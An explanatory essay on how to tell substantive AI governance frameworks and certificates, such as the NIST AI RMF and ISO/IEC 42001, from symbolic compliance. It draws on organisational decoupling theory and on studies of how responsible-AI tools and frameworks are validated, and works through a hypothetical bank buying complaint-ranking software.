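# Telling substantive AI governance frameworks from symbolic compliance products

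## What AI governance frameworks and certificates are

An AI governance framework is a published set of policies, processes and controls that an organisation says it uses to manage the risks of its AI. A control is a specific measure against a risk, such as a review that a new model must pass before release. Governments, standards bodies, industry groups and AI companies all write frameworks, and the risks they cover range from biased hiring software to models that could help someone build a weapon. Companies pay auditors to examine them against these frameworks and issue certificates or reports, which the companies show to customers, investors and regulators.

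Customers want proof because they can rarely inspect an AI system themselves. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about AI risk is a major barrier to companies adopting the technology, and that auditing, procurement, insurance and due diligence can help to govern AI alongside the law. They express the value of an AI investment to a cautious buyer as

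RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average expected return, σ(X) is how widely the possible outcomes vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation. A certificate that leads the buyer to expect less variation makes the purchase look better. But the buyer only ever has an estimate of σ(X), and the estimate can fall while the real spread of outcomes stays where it was. The vendor makes the sale either way, so a buyer needs some means of telling whether anything stands behind the certificate.

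### The main types

The best-known American framework is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance that Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to develop. It divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture across the organisation. Map establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect, Measure assesses the risks, and Manage deals with them. Each function has smaller outcomes within it. Under Govern, for instance, an organisation has a way to inventory its AI systems and a process for retiring them safely.

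The framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may select only some of the categories. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so each organisation decides how much risk to accept. NIST also publishes a companion Playbook of suggestions, from which users may borrow "as many – or as few" as apply to them. This flexibility makes the framework usable by both a hospital and a software start-up, but it also leaves auditors without a fixed standard to measure organisations against.

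NIST does not issue certificates for its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), so a vendor that claims NIST has certified its product is wrong. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, says "NIST AI RMF certification" refers only to private training courses, but the RAI Institute also runs a private certification programme that incorporates the framework's concepts.

A company that wants a certificate usually turns to ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how well its products perform. For example, a certified company must have a process for assessing the risks of its AI, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for the AI itself. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*,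 a sales page from a large certifier, accurately describes the service as independent verification of "effective processes to govern AI responsibly", though a customer reading quickly could easily mistake this for an assessment of the product.

Many software vendors also hold a SOC 2 report, which is older than the AI standards and mainly concerns the security and handling of data. SOC 2 is an attestation report, meaning an auditor's written opinion on a company's description of its controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and an accounting firm gives the opinion. In a Type I report, the auditor considers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The auditor lists any exceptions in the report, and these are worth reading.

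Developers of the most capable models also publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding when to hold back a model. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each company mostly judges for itself whether it has followed its rules.

Finally, compliance automation software collects or generates the documents a company needs to pass an audit. Some products do more. PointGuard AI's *What is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)?* advertises "real-time evidence and reporting tools" for following the NIST framework, in the same package as monitoring and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Based on the vendor's description, a customer could use the product to find faults in its AI, or could mostly use the reporting tools.

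### Who writes, audits, accredits, pays and relies

At least formally, different organisations write ISO/IEC 42001 and certify companies against it. A joint ISO and IEC committee writes the standard. ISO does not issue certificates. Certification bodies, mostly private firms, audit a company and then state that it meets the standard.

Accreditation bodies check certifiers and officially recognize those that are competent and impartial. In the United States, this recognition, called accreditation, comes from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). The audit firm Schellman was the first certifier that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, according to two Schellman staff members, Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*.

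In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems, on top of the general rules for all management system auditors. A note in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025), the final draft, says that accreditors can assess certifiers against it. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because this is "a new certification market". Some certificates are older than those criteria. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its accredited certificate in November 2024, eight months before the final version of the standard came out. That doesn't make the AWS audit a poor one, but the date on an early certificate is worth checking.

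These jobs are also not cleanly separated. BSI is Britain's national standards body, but it also sells certification. Thailand Business News' *Loyalty Juggernaut Advances Responsible AI with ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026), a press release from a maker of loyalty-scheme software, names BSI as the certifier. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) owns ANAB. It also provides the secretariat of the committee that writes the standard, according to the title page of an ISO draft. Such overlaps are common in the standards world and don't prove anything about any particular audit.

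The company under audit chooses and pays the certifier, which in turn pays fees to its accreditor. Tomei and colleagues describe many of these organisations as private regulators that "compete to sell to targets", meaning the companies they examine. The buyer who relies on the certificate usually has no contract with the auditor.

### Following one sale

Suppose a bank wants to buy software that reads and ranks customers' complaints so that staff can deal with the most serious first. The software might rank complaints written in clumsy English last. The bank's purchasing team asks the vendor for proof that it manages risks like this.

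The vendor cannot get a certificate from NIST, so it chooses ISO/IEC 42001 and perhaps buys compliance software to assemble the paperwork. It then decides what the certificate will cover. Manimbo and Sigman stress that a client certifies "a very explicit scope", which names the AI systems covered and the client's role as a developer, provider or user of AI. The AWS certificate, as announced, covered four services, Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A customer using another AWS service could not assume that the audit had covered it. Our bank likewise needs to check which products its vendor's certificate covers, because a vendor with six products may have put only two in scope.

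The vendor hires a certifier, whose auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records. If they are satisfied, the certifier issues the certificate and returns each year for a shorter surveillance audit. (AWS reported that it passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.) The vendor sends the bank the certificate, a short document that lists the company, the standard, the scope and the dates. The vendor normally keeps the detailed audit report unless the bank insists on seeing it.

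The bank's next step depends partly on how the vendor presents the certificate. Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, claimed in a press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), that its certificate meant clients could now "entirely bypass these multi-month vendor review cycles on day one". Airship, which sells customer-messaging software, more modestly promised in *Airship Achieves ISO 42001 Certification, Clearing the Path for Responsible Enterprise AI* (2026) that businesses could "streamline procurement". Manimbo and Sigman, certifiers with an obvious interest in the matter, report that companies which treat governance as a signal of trust see less friction in their sales.

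Aventra's version goes too far. A certificate for well-run processes can reasonably spare the bank some questions about whether the vendor has a risk register or who signs off on releases, but the bank still has to ask how the software ranks complaints in clumsy English. Nobody in the story so far has had to answer that question. Even Manimbo and Sigman, when asked what evidence is most credible, listed measurements such as bias scores and drift in a model's performance alongside the frameworks.

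The bank's customers also rely on the certificate, without knowing it, and its regulator may come across it during an examination. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has issued its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. The text says "Super Intelligence" throughout because, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The framework's sixteen components include vendor risk, testing and independent challenge. An examiner who accepts the bank's file on the vendor is relying on an audit at two removes.

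### How many there are

The OCC document is one of a growing number of AI governance documents. Butler, a security executive at a health company, complains in *The AI governance conversation is happening in the wrong room* that the list of frameworks to choose from "grows monthly". NIST alone added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical-infrastructure profile in April 2026, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page carries a notice that the original text is under revision. In August 2026, NIST released a draft on how to design evaluations of AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. Newer schemes also build on older ones. For example, AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act.

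The best available count comes from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. In 2026 it mapped 18 AI-security initiatives across a dozen countries and found that at least six such efforts had launched between April and August of that year. Seven of the 18 were working on the security of AI agents, with no visible coordination between most of them. Google and Microsoft each took part in ten of the 18.

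Zenity's list of 18 initiatives includes government programmes, such as a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, so it is not a count of coalitions, as people sometimes cite it. It is not a count of frameworks either, since one initiative may publish several or none. Zenity marks each initiative as shipped, early stage, opaque or dormant, where dormant means a publicised launch followed by nothing verifiable for over a year. Some have yet to produce anything. The list still gives a fair idea of how quickly initiatives are appearing and where the effort is going. Only two or three of the 18 work on certification and compliance. Zenity concludes that most AI safety governance is voluntary and self-reported. This conclusion calls for some caution because Zenity would like to sell the remedy, but it is consistent with the other evidence that guidance has multiplied much faster than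 the means of checking it.

### What would make a framework substantive

A framework is substantive if having it changes what the organisation does and lowers the risk the framework names. A certified company's good behaviour doesn't prove this, because careful companies may be the ones that seek certificates. The test is whether the same company would have acted differently, and done more harm, without the framework. One place to look is the decision to release a product. NIST expects users of its framework to gain "explicit processes for making go/no-go" decisions about putting systems into use. If every such decision over several years has been "go", on the original date and with no changes, there is reason to question whether the process affects releases.

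The definition is awkward for a vendor that already did everything right and then paid for an audit. Its framework doesn't count as substantive because the vendor changed nothing, even though the certificate gives the bank true and useful information. That information may be enough for a buyer, but it should not satisfy a regulator who wants to know whether requiring certificates would make AI safer.

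A framework can fall short in three different ways, and the complaint software can illustrate all of them. The vendor's policy might require a reviewer to check, before every release, that the software does not rank complaints lower because they are written in clumsy English.

The first failure is fraud, in which someone knowingly states a falsehood. The vendor invents records of reviews that nobody did, or the auditor signs without checking.

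In symbolic adoption, a vendor adopts a framework for the approval it brings and changes little in practice. It can do this without lying. The policy is real and a reviewer fills in the form, but the vendor releases the product on the date its sales team promised, regardless of what the reviewer wrote. Butler sees something similar in human oversight of AI decisions, a popular safeguard. She writes that "human in the loop" has become "a design claim more than a control".

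Compliance can also be sincere but useless. The reviewers may take the job seriously and sometimes hold up a release, but if all their test complaints are in tidy English, they will never see the fault they are looking for, and the ranking will stay as unfair as before. Scholars of organisations treat symbolic adoption and this failure as two forms of "decoupling", a lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does or achieves.

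Buyers benefit from knowing which of these problems they face, because the remedies hardly overlap. Criminal penalties may deter a vendor from forging records, but they don't help reviewers who are using the wrong test set. A more thorough auditor could catch the forgery and might well notice that no review ever delayed a release. But the same auditor could spend a month with the sincere vendor, find every form complete and every meeting held, and renew the certificate, because the fault only appears when someone enters a badly written complaint into the software.

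## How policy separates from practice, and practice from results

Sociologists were studying rules that organizations adopt but don't follow long before anyone sold AI governance. Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) set out the theory that most later work builds on or disputes. Many of its examples come from schools and hospitals, but they apply fairly well to software companies.

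### Adopting a structure for the approval it brings

Meyer and Rowan separate an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles, policies and programmes) from the work people do there every day. They explain formal structure by the legitimacy it brings, whereas the usual explanation is that it coordinates the work. People come to expect certain structures of any responsible organisation. When an organisation adopts them, customers, funders, courts and its own staff accept it as proper and are less likely to question what it does, whether or not the structures improve the work. Meyer and Rowan call such structures "myths" because people assume their value without checking it, though a myth may happen to be effective.

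A No Smoking sign helps protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces the rule. Firms commission economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes, because the forecasts reassure investors and, if a plan fails, let managers show that they were prudent. An AI risk register could easily serve both purposes.

General rules often fit badly with particular work. An organisation could refuse the rules and lose approval, or follow them rigidly and let the work suffer. It could also admit that the structure doesn't fit, or promise to reform it, but either would concede that the present structure is inadequate. Many organisations instead keep the structure and let the work depart from it. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers hand the work to professionals and don't supervise it closely. They state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results.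 They also inspect only for show, since a real inspection might expose the gap between the structure and the work.

Outsiders often help keep policy separate from practice. Meyer and Rowan observed that accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments tend to accept credentials at face value because doing so keeps relationships steadier than inspection would. A bank does the same when it files its vendor's certificate without reading the scope.

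Meyer and Rowan did not think of this as fraud. Staff who believe in the organisation may work hard, informally, to make it run well behind the official structure, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. Their paper was theoretical and offered propositions for others to test. They expected the theory to fit some organisations better than others. A carmaker can't rely on ceremony for long because customers can inspect its cars, but a school's results are much harder to inspect. AI software probably falls in between, since the bank could test it but may never have tried.

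### Why the documents look alike

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) names three pressures that make organisations grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others with power over the organisation. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, as organisations that don't know what to do copy others. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members bring the same training and ideas wherever they work. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* traces Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's interest in the subject to Yale in the early 1980s, where Powell used to see colourfully dressed students change into muted business clothes before job interviews.

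All three could occur in AI governance. A large bank might require every vendor to hold the same certificate. A start-up unsure what an AI policy should contain might copy a better-known rival's. Compliance managers who took the same course might write the same procedures at different firms. A company could respond to all three without asking whether the procedures reduce harm.

Near-identical policies are therefore weak evidence that companies copied each other to deceive, because honest companies under the same pressures would also write similar policies. They are also weak evidence of quality. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in one industry to resemble each other on paper and vary considerably in practice. If they were right, a bank that chooses between three vendors by reading their frameworks will miss much of the difference between them.

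### How companies come to define compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied these ideas to American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define "discrimination", according to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast page that summarises her 1992 article. Employers had to work out for themselves what the law required. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, wrote anti-discrimination policies and created internal complaint procedures. Outsiders could easily see these measures, and managers could usually fit them around how they already ran the business.

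Edelman used the term "symbolic structures" for things like equal-opportunity offices, including the ones that changed how a firm hired and promoted people. It was much easier for an outsider to confirm that such an office existed than to find out whether it made any difference.

The second half of the theory, which Edelman (2016) developed in *Working Law*, concerns the courts. Personnel managers and lawyers spread the new offices and procedures until people expected a law-abiding employer to have them. Judges came to share that expectation and began to treat the presence of a policy or complaint procedure as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether it worked. Edelman calls this the endogeneity of law, meaning that the law takes part of its content from the organisations it regulates.

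Edelman's account goes further than Meyer and Rowan's, in which a thorough inspection would reveal the gap between policy and practice. In hers, even a thorough inspection may find full compliance, because companies helped decide what compliance means. The same could happen to a law that requires "reasonable care" with AI. Companies respond with a committee, a risk register and a certificate, and after some years judges may equate reasonable care with these measures. Some legislators have sped this up by writing deference to named frameworks into the law.

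### From unused policies to useless ones

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish policy-practice decoupling, where an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, from means-ends decoupling, where it carries out the policy but doesn't get the intended result. A company that ignores its own policy takes a bigger risk when more people check, and they argue that growing demands for accountability have pushed organisations to bring their practices into line with their policies. In their view, means-ends decoupling is now more common and more consequential, though researchers have paid it less attention.

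The shift happens because inspectors can check practices more easily than results. An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a company held a review on 3 March and that two people signed the form, but confirming that the review prevented any harm might take months, if it can be done at all. A company under pressure improves whatever the inspector checks, so it actually holds the reviews and staff spend hours on them, but the harm may continue.

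*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) reviews the research on decoupling and describes the same path, in which organizations adopt a policy symbolically, come under closer monitoring, and then make a sincere effort that misses its goal. One example is the British police service, which adopted part-time working but ended up with only slightly more part-time posts. Another is a research consortium whose partners committed substantial resources and still failed to reach their project's goal.

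When the link between means and ends is unclear, Bromley and Powell expect organisations to become more complex internally, reform themselves continually, and often divert resources from their main goals. The accounting scholar Michael Power noticed an early sign of these side effects in the 1990s, when organisations created committees and officers specifically to manage audits. An AI governance office that spends most of its year preparing for the next audit would fit this description, even if its staff were conscientious.

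How common this is remains uncertain. Bromley and Powell based their argument on a critical review of existing studies and did not count cases. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) used interviews with the leaders of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some charities never really put their plans into practice, while others made planning a routine with no clear connection to the charity's purpose.

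Bromley and colleagues use "ends" to mean the organisation's own main goals, so a company's recycling scheme could count as decoupled even if it recycled a great deal. Someone judging an AI control would do better to ask whether it achieves its intended result. For a bias review, that means checking whether it reduces bias, regardless of its effect on the vendor's profits.

### When strict rules defeat their purpose

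Wijen (2014) argues in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that replacing a loose standard that companies don't follow with a stricter one can make the results worse. He wrote about sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, which operate in what he calls opaque fields, where observers have trouble seeing what companies do and what effects this has.

Wijen names three sources of opacity. Causal complexity means that many connected factors produce the outcome, so nobody can say with confidence what a given rule achieved. Practice multiplicity means that companies work in very different ways and settings, which makes it hard to know whom to copy. Behavioural invisibility means that outsiders can't readily observe the conduct in question, as when buyers can't tell from the look or taste of a chocolate bar whether children picked the cocoa.

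In such a field, companies can easily pretend to comply, and even honest ones may not know how to comply. The people who write standards respond with specific, uniform rules, strong incentives and a single set of best practices to teach everyone. Wijen thinks this secures compliance, but a uniform rule can't take account of local conditions or side effects, and it stops companies from trying something better. His main illustration is a complete ban on child labour. Critics of Fairtrade reported that small farmers feared enforcement would cut family incomes and, with them, children's chances of going to school. A standard that limited children's hours and tasks and made employers provide schooling might do more good in a very poor region, but it would be much harder to inspect.

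Wijen argues that in an opaque field, closing one gap tends to widen the other. His article is conceptual, and the farmers' reports illustrate the argument but don't measure the size of the effect. Researchers have measured the effects of several ISO standards, with mixed results. Wijen also limits his claim to opaque fields. In athletics, where everyone can see who crossed the line first, strict anti-doping tests need not interfere with fair play.

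Is AI opaque in this sense? The complaint-ranking software that the bank bought is a reasonable test.

The ranking has complex causes, including the training data, the mix of customers and how staff treat the complaints at the bottom of the queue. If staff rarely read those complaints, they rarely mark one as serious. If a vendor later trains the software on staff decisions, the software will learn to treat such complaints as unimportant. The result of the ranking then becomes one of its causes, which is one of the complications Wijen describes. Practices also vary widely. The same model might rank complaints at a bank and symptoms at a clinic, and a test that suits one use would be of little help in assessing the other.

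AI differs from cocoa in how visible its faults are to outsiders, because the software itself carries evidence of them and chocolate doesn't. Outsiders usually can't watch a vendor's release meetings, but anyone with access to the software can write the same complaint in tidy and clumsy English, submit both versions and compare the rankings. They can repeat this thousands of times at little cost. However, a rare failure may not turn up in any test, and the vendor can change the model a week later.

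AI is therefore opaque in two of Wijen's senses and partly opaque in the third. His trade-off should apply most strongly to rules about a vendor's internal procedures, and less to rules about behaviour that a buyer can measure. Unfortunately, management system standards consist mainly of rules about procedures.

### A bias review that fails in two ways

Policy-practice decoupling occurs when the vendor releases on the date its sales team promised, regardless of what its reviewer wrote. Suppose the vendor set up the bias review to satisfy the bank's questionnaire, and the reviewer has no power to stop a release. She notes a concern about the ranking of some complaints, but the vendor still releases the new version on Friday, as promised.

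The following year the bank also asks for proof that a failed review stops a release, so the vendor lets the reviewer block releases and adopts a fixed rule. The software must place at least 90% of serious complaints in the top fifth of the queue for customers of each age group and sex. The vendor tests every version on the same 1,000 serious complaints. One version fails, and the vendor holds it back for three weeks while engineers fix it. The next version scores 94% overall, with no group below 92%, and the reviewer approves it. An auditor reviewing this would see that the policy changes decisions.

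But every complaint in the test set is in tidy English. In the bank's real queue, one serious complaint in ten is not, and the software places only half of those in the top fifth. If it still manages 94% on the rest, its overall score in use is

0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 50% = 89.6%

which is so close to the required 90% that the bank may not notice anything wrong. The customers who write clumsy English have gained nothing from the review. This is means-ends decoupling, and to find it, someone has to look at what happens to the customers. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) makes a similar point about research on corporate social responsibility, where scholars had concentrated on whether companies carry out their programmes and now need to study the effects on society and the environment.

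Wijen's trade-off appears when someone tries to improve the test. An engineer proposes replacing the standard complaints with each customer's real complaints from last month. This would probably catch the fault, but the test would differ for every customer and every month, and a less honest vendor could pick easy complaints. An auditor who wants comparable records therefore has good reason to prefer the fixed set.

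Wijen suggests ways to reduce the conflict that work fairly well here. One is to combine a few universal rules with "niche institutions", his term for supplementary rules for particular settings. The standard might require every vendor to test on complaints from the customer's actual users and to hold back any version that fails, while separate rules for banks specify how to draw the sample. He also recommends working out a rule's side effects in advance, for instance by simulation. Finally, he recommends choosing and training adopters to care about the goal as well as the rule; in this case, a reviewer who cared about the customers might have questioned why all the test complaints were so well written.

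### Deliberate or muddled

In the first year, the vendor might have been deceiving the bank or just badly organised. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, found both explanations among 17 multinational corporations. From 359 interviews with people inside and outside the firms, they found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons.

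Crilly and colleagues traced the difference to the firm's surroundings and its managers, in cases where local managers responded without firm-wide coordination. They use "faking it" for cases where outsiders knew much less than the firm did and managers deliberately separated policy from practice, depending on how they saw their own interests. They use "muddling through" for cases where outsiders wanted incompatible things and the gap emerged unplanned, with the outcome depending on how far managers agreed about what was happening.

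The bias review could have gone wrong in either way. Perhaps the head of sales knew that the bank would never see the reviewer's notes and decided that the Friday deadline mattered more. Or perhaps the bank's compliance team wanted a thorough review, its operations team wanted the new version on Friday, and three managers at the vendor each assumed that another had resolved the conflict. The form would look the same in both cases, so a gap between policy and practice doesn't prove that somebody lied, and a vendor's evident sincerity is not much reassurance either. We can't determine which explanation is more common from Crilly and colleagues' in-depth study of 17 firms, especially among AI vendors, which they did not study.

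### When a gesture becomes real

Symbolic adoption can become substantive. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, replied to Wijen that his trade-off assumes too static a world. When a company publicly commits to a value, critics can hold it to that commitment. Managers who made the commitment for the sake of the company's image find that they can't comfortably back out, which Haack and Schoeneborn call moral entrapment. The company's public statements then start to change its practice, and it may even revise its goals.

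They also dislike the term "means-ends decoupling" because they think it is confusing to use "decoupling" for two different problems. In their view, an unused policy raises a question about how organisations win approval, while a policy that is used but doesn't work is a technical problem of performance. That seems fair as a point about theory, but the term is still in use.

Their reply contains no new data, but it cites a study that shows the change. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik followed a post-communist government agency that had adopted formal budgeting rules but kept allocating money much as before. The agency also hired staff whose training and outlook suited the new rules. As these staff grew in number and influence, the agency began to budget by the rules it had adopted for show. Wijen himself accepts that symbolic adoption tends to become substantive, and he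 quotes a research review that found decoupling infrequent where companies had used training to build an ethics code into daily work.

The vendor's reviewer might have a similar effect. The company hired her to satisfy a questionnaire, but she now has a job title, a written policy to cite and a file of concerns that colleagues overruled. If the bank asks about that file, or if one of her warnings proves right, she becomes harder to ignore. But she might instead give up and leave after a year, and the vendor could replace her with someone who completes the questionnaire faster.

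## Whether the contents of AI governance frameworks have been tested

Even if the vendor keeps its reviewer, lets her stop a release and follows every procedure in its framework, the benefit to the bank's customers depends on whether the procedures work. Researchers have seldom checked this.

### Usability and effectiveness

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) distinguishes a tool's usability from its effectiveness. Usability is how easily a given group of people can apply the tool. Effectiveness is how far someone can show that using it caused the desired result in a particular setting. For a dataset documentation template, a usability study would test whether engineers can fill it in without help, and an effectiveness study would test whether people at a company that uses it misuse data less often.

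A template can be easy to fill in and change nothing, just as the vendor's standard test complaints were easy to use but didn't reveal the fault in the ranking.

Berman and colleagues reviewed published evaluations of "responsible AI tools", which include bias-measuring software, design guides, documentation templates and audit procedures. They found 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 tools. Most were small lab studies of usability, and most did not consider whether the tool changed AI development as its makers intended. Berman and colleagues, who have built such tools themselves, say this is because toolmakers have little time and money, and because people may not agree on what to measure for a goal like fairness.

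### How many tools anyone has checked

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a larger count in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus, two indexes of academic papers, for combinations of terms such as "AI governance" and "responsible AI auditing". They took the top 100 results for each combination and removed duplicates, which left 1,313 papers. Only 416 were relevant, as many were about other subjects, such as using AI to audit company accounts. They then kept tools that came with a concrete method, such as code or a questionnaire, and a clear indication of who should use them or at what stage. They dropped statements of principle, tools closed to the public and tools that suited only one organisation or one type of model, which left 226 tools.

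They labelled each tool by the roles and stages of development it addressed, and by whether its makers reported any check of usability or effectiveness. For 82 of the 226, or 36.3%, the makers did. (The paper puts the number without a check at 151, but its own percentages imply 144.)

Even 36.3% is generous, because Kuehnert and colleagues counted hypothetical case studies as validation. In a hypothetical case study, a tool's makers invent a situation and show how someone would use the tool in it. This shows what the makers intended, but not whether other people would use the tool that way or whether it would prevent any harm. Model cards, short documents describing a model's intended use and performance, count as validated because their makers worked through two hypothetical cases. Later research found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy led people to overlook other harms.

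The count is too strict in one respect, because it covers only what a tool's own documentation mentions and so misses any independent study published afterwards. Kuehnert and colleagues reply that a busy organisation is unlikely to look for one. They also report that two of them agreed very closely when labelling roles and stages, but they give no agreement figure for the validation label, which is the one that matters here. The 36.3% figure includes usability checks, so the share of tools whose makers published evidence of effectiveness must be lower, but the paper does not give that share.

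The 36% figure covers only tools. Kuehnert and colleagues set frameworks aside as higher-level guidance, so their study doesn't support the claim that 36% of AI governance frameworks have been validated. The finding still matters for frameworks, because a company that follows one has to measure bias or monitor a model, and will often use a tool like these to do it. Only 26.8% of the validated tools addressed monitoring, compared with 59.8% that addressed building the statistical model. The fault in the complaint software would show up mainly in monitoring.

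### What practitioners do with the tools

Most studies of how companies use these tools rely on interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal a lot about where people get stuck, but not much about whether the AI improved.

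Early studies found that fairness testing depended on a few enthusiasts, whereas more recent ones describe established procedures. In one study, practitioners said a Google design guide had alerted them to risks to customers that they had overlooked. This is better evidence than a report that the guide was easy to read, but it doesn't prove that the guide is effective.

However, more than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise for it. In one, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, and used the ones they picked to justify the model. In another, participants tried to remove sex bias by deleting sex from the data, though other details about a person can easily stand in for it. In both cases, an auditor who asked for evidence of a fairness test would have received some. So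 a buyer can't infer from a good result with expert users that the same control works at a vendor with no experts.

### A simulated test of the NIST framework

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tried to test a whole framework, NIST's AI RMF, by having a language model play the staff of a consumer lender. It took four roles: a senior executive of the whole company, an executive in charge of one business line, a middle manager, and a "system owner" close to the AI's daily use. Each dealt with two systems, a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan risk and a language-model "copilot" that helps the staff who assess applications.

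There were also three hard cases. In the first, the lender had made a borderline decision against an applicant and given a weak justification for it. In the second, there was an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, but the cause was unclear and nobody was clearly accountable. In the third, staff had drifted from the intended way of working and relied too heavily on the AI. There were 24 combinations in all, and GPT-5.5 wrote five responses to each, for a total of 120. Every prompt included the NIST framework and asked how the person would use it, who had the authority to act and how this would affect the risk.

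A language model then scored the responses against a fixed rubric, which gave no credit for polish or for paperwork alone. A response had "governance value" if the work it described would help the organisation see a problem, make a decision about it or correct it. It counted as plausible risk reduction if it also gave a concrete mechanism for making harm less likely or less severe.

All 120 responses got full marks for turning the framework into tasks that suited the role, but only 57 reached governance value and 22 reached plausible risk reduction. The senior executive reached governance value in all 30 responses, the business-line executive in 18, the middle manager in six and the system owner in three. Governance value was about equally common for the two systems, at 27 of 60 responses for the scoring model and 30 of 60 for the copilot, but plausible risk reduction was reached in 17 responses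 for the scoring model and five for the copilot. None of the 20 responses about staff relying too heavily on the copilot reached plausible risk reduction. Simons and Broniatowski think this is because a scoring model has thresholds and error rates that a manager can adjust, while much of the copilot's risk lies in how people use it.

The difference between roles matches the experience of the vendor's reviewer, who in her first year could see a problem but couldn't stop a release. But the study's design made that difference likely. A model playing a senior executive can write that it suspends the system, while one playing a system owner has to refer the matter to someone more senior. Simons and Broniatowski accept that the result reflects authority and not better reasoning. They also report that no response reduced risk without first having governance value, but this was almost guaranteed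 because the rubric defined risk reduction as a step beyond governance value.

The larger problem is that every prompt included the framework. GPT-5.5 might have given much the same advice about apparent discrimination in lending without it, and with no responses for comparison, we can't tell from the experiment what the framework added. Simons and Broniatowski do not claim to predict how real staff would behave, and they list the simulation, the single industry and the unvalidated scoring as limits. Quoting 22 out of 120 as the framework's success rate would be a mistake. The study is more useful as a source of ideas to test in real companies, especially the idea that frameworks fail where the people who notice a problem can't get anyone to fix it.

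### Asking companies whether their governance works

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that helps to settle disputes out of court, published *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026) through its research arm, the AAA-ICDR Institute. The study surveyed 500 senior legal and executive leaders at large American and Canadian organisations. While 87% of respondents said their organisation had some form of AI governance, only 22% said it worked effectively.

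The other frameworks may still be useful. In the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Governance Gap*, 56% of respondents described good structures with inconsistent execution, and another 20% saw a significant gap between policy and practice. These are mostly complaints that staff don't follow the policies, so they don't show whether following the policies would reduce harm.

The 22% are no easier to interpret. A general counsel might say that governance works because no regulator has complained, and a head of technology might say so because reviews finish on time. The complaint-software vendor would have sincerely said the same once its reviewer could block releases and the test score reached 94%. Respondents can't report faults they don't know about, which is the main limitation of this kind of survey, and a larger sample would not fix it.

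The answers also vary with how much AI a company uses. In the American Arbitration Association's *Building AI Governance Discipline Before You Need It*, 58% of extensive users said their governance worked, against 10% of moderate users and none of the limited users. Extensive users may have learned from experience to govern AI better, or they may want to believe their controls work because they have staked a lot on AI. Yet limited users were more likely than extensive users to report ongoing monitoring, and the association suggests that respondents may have understood "monitoring" differently. If so, they probably understood "works" differently too.

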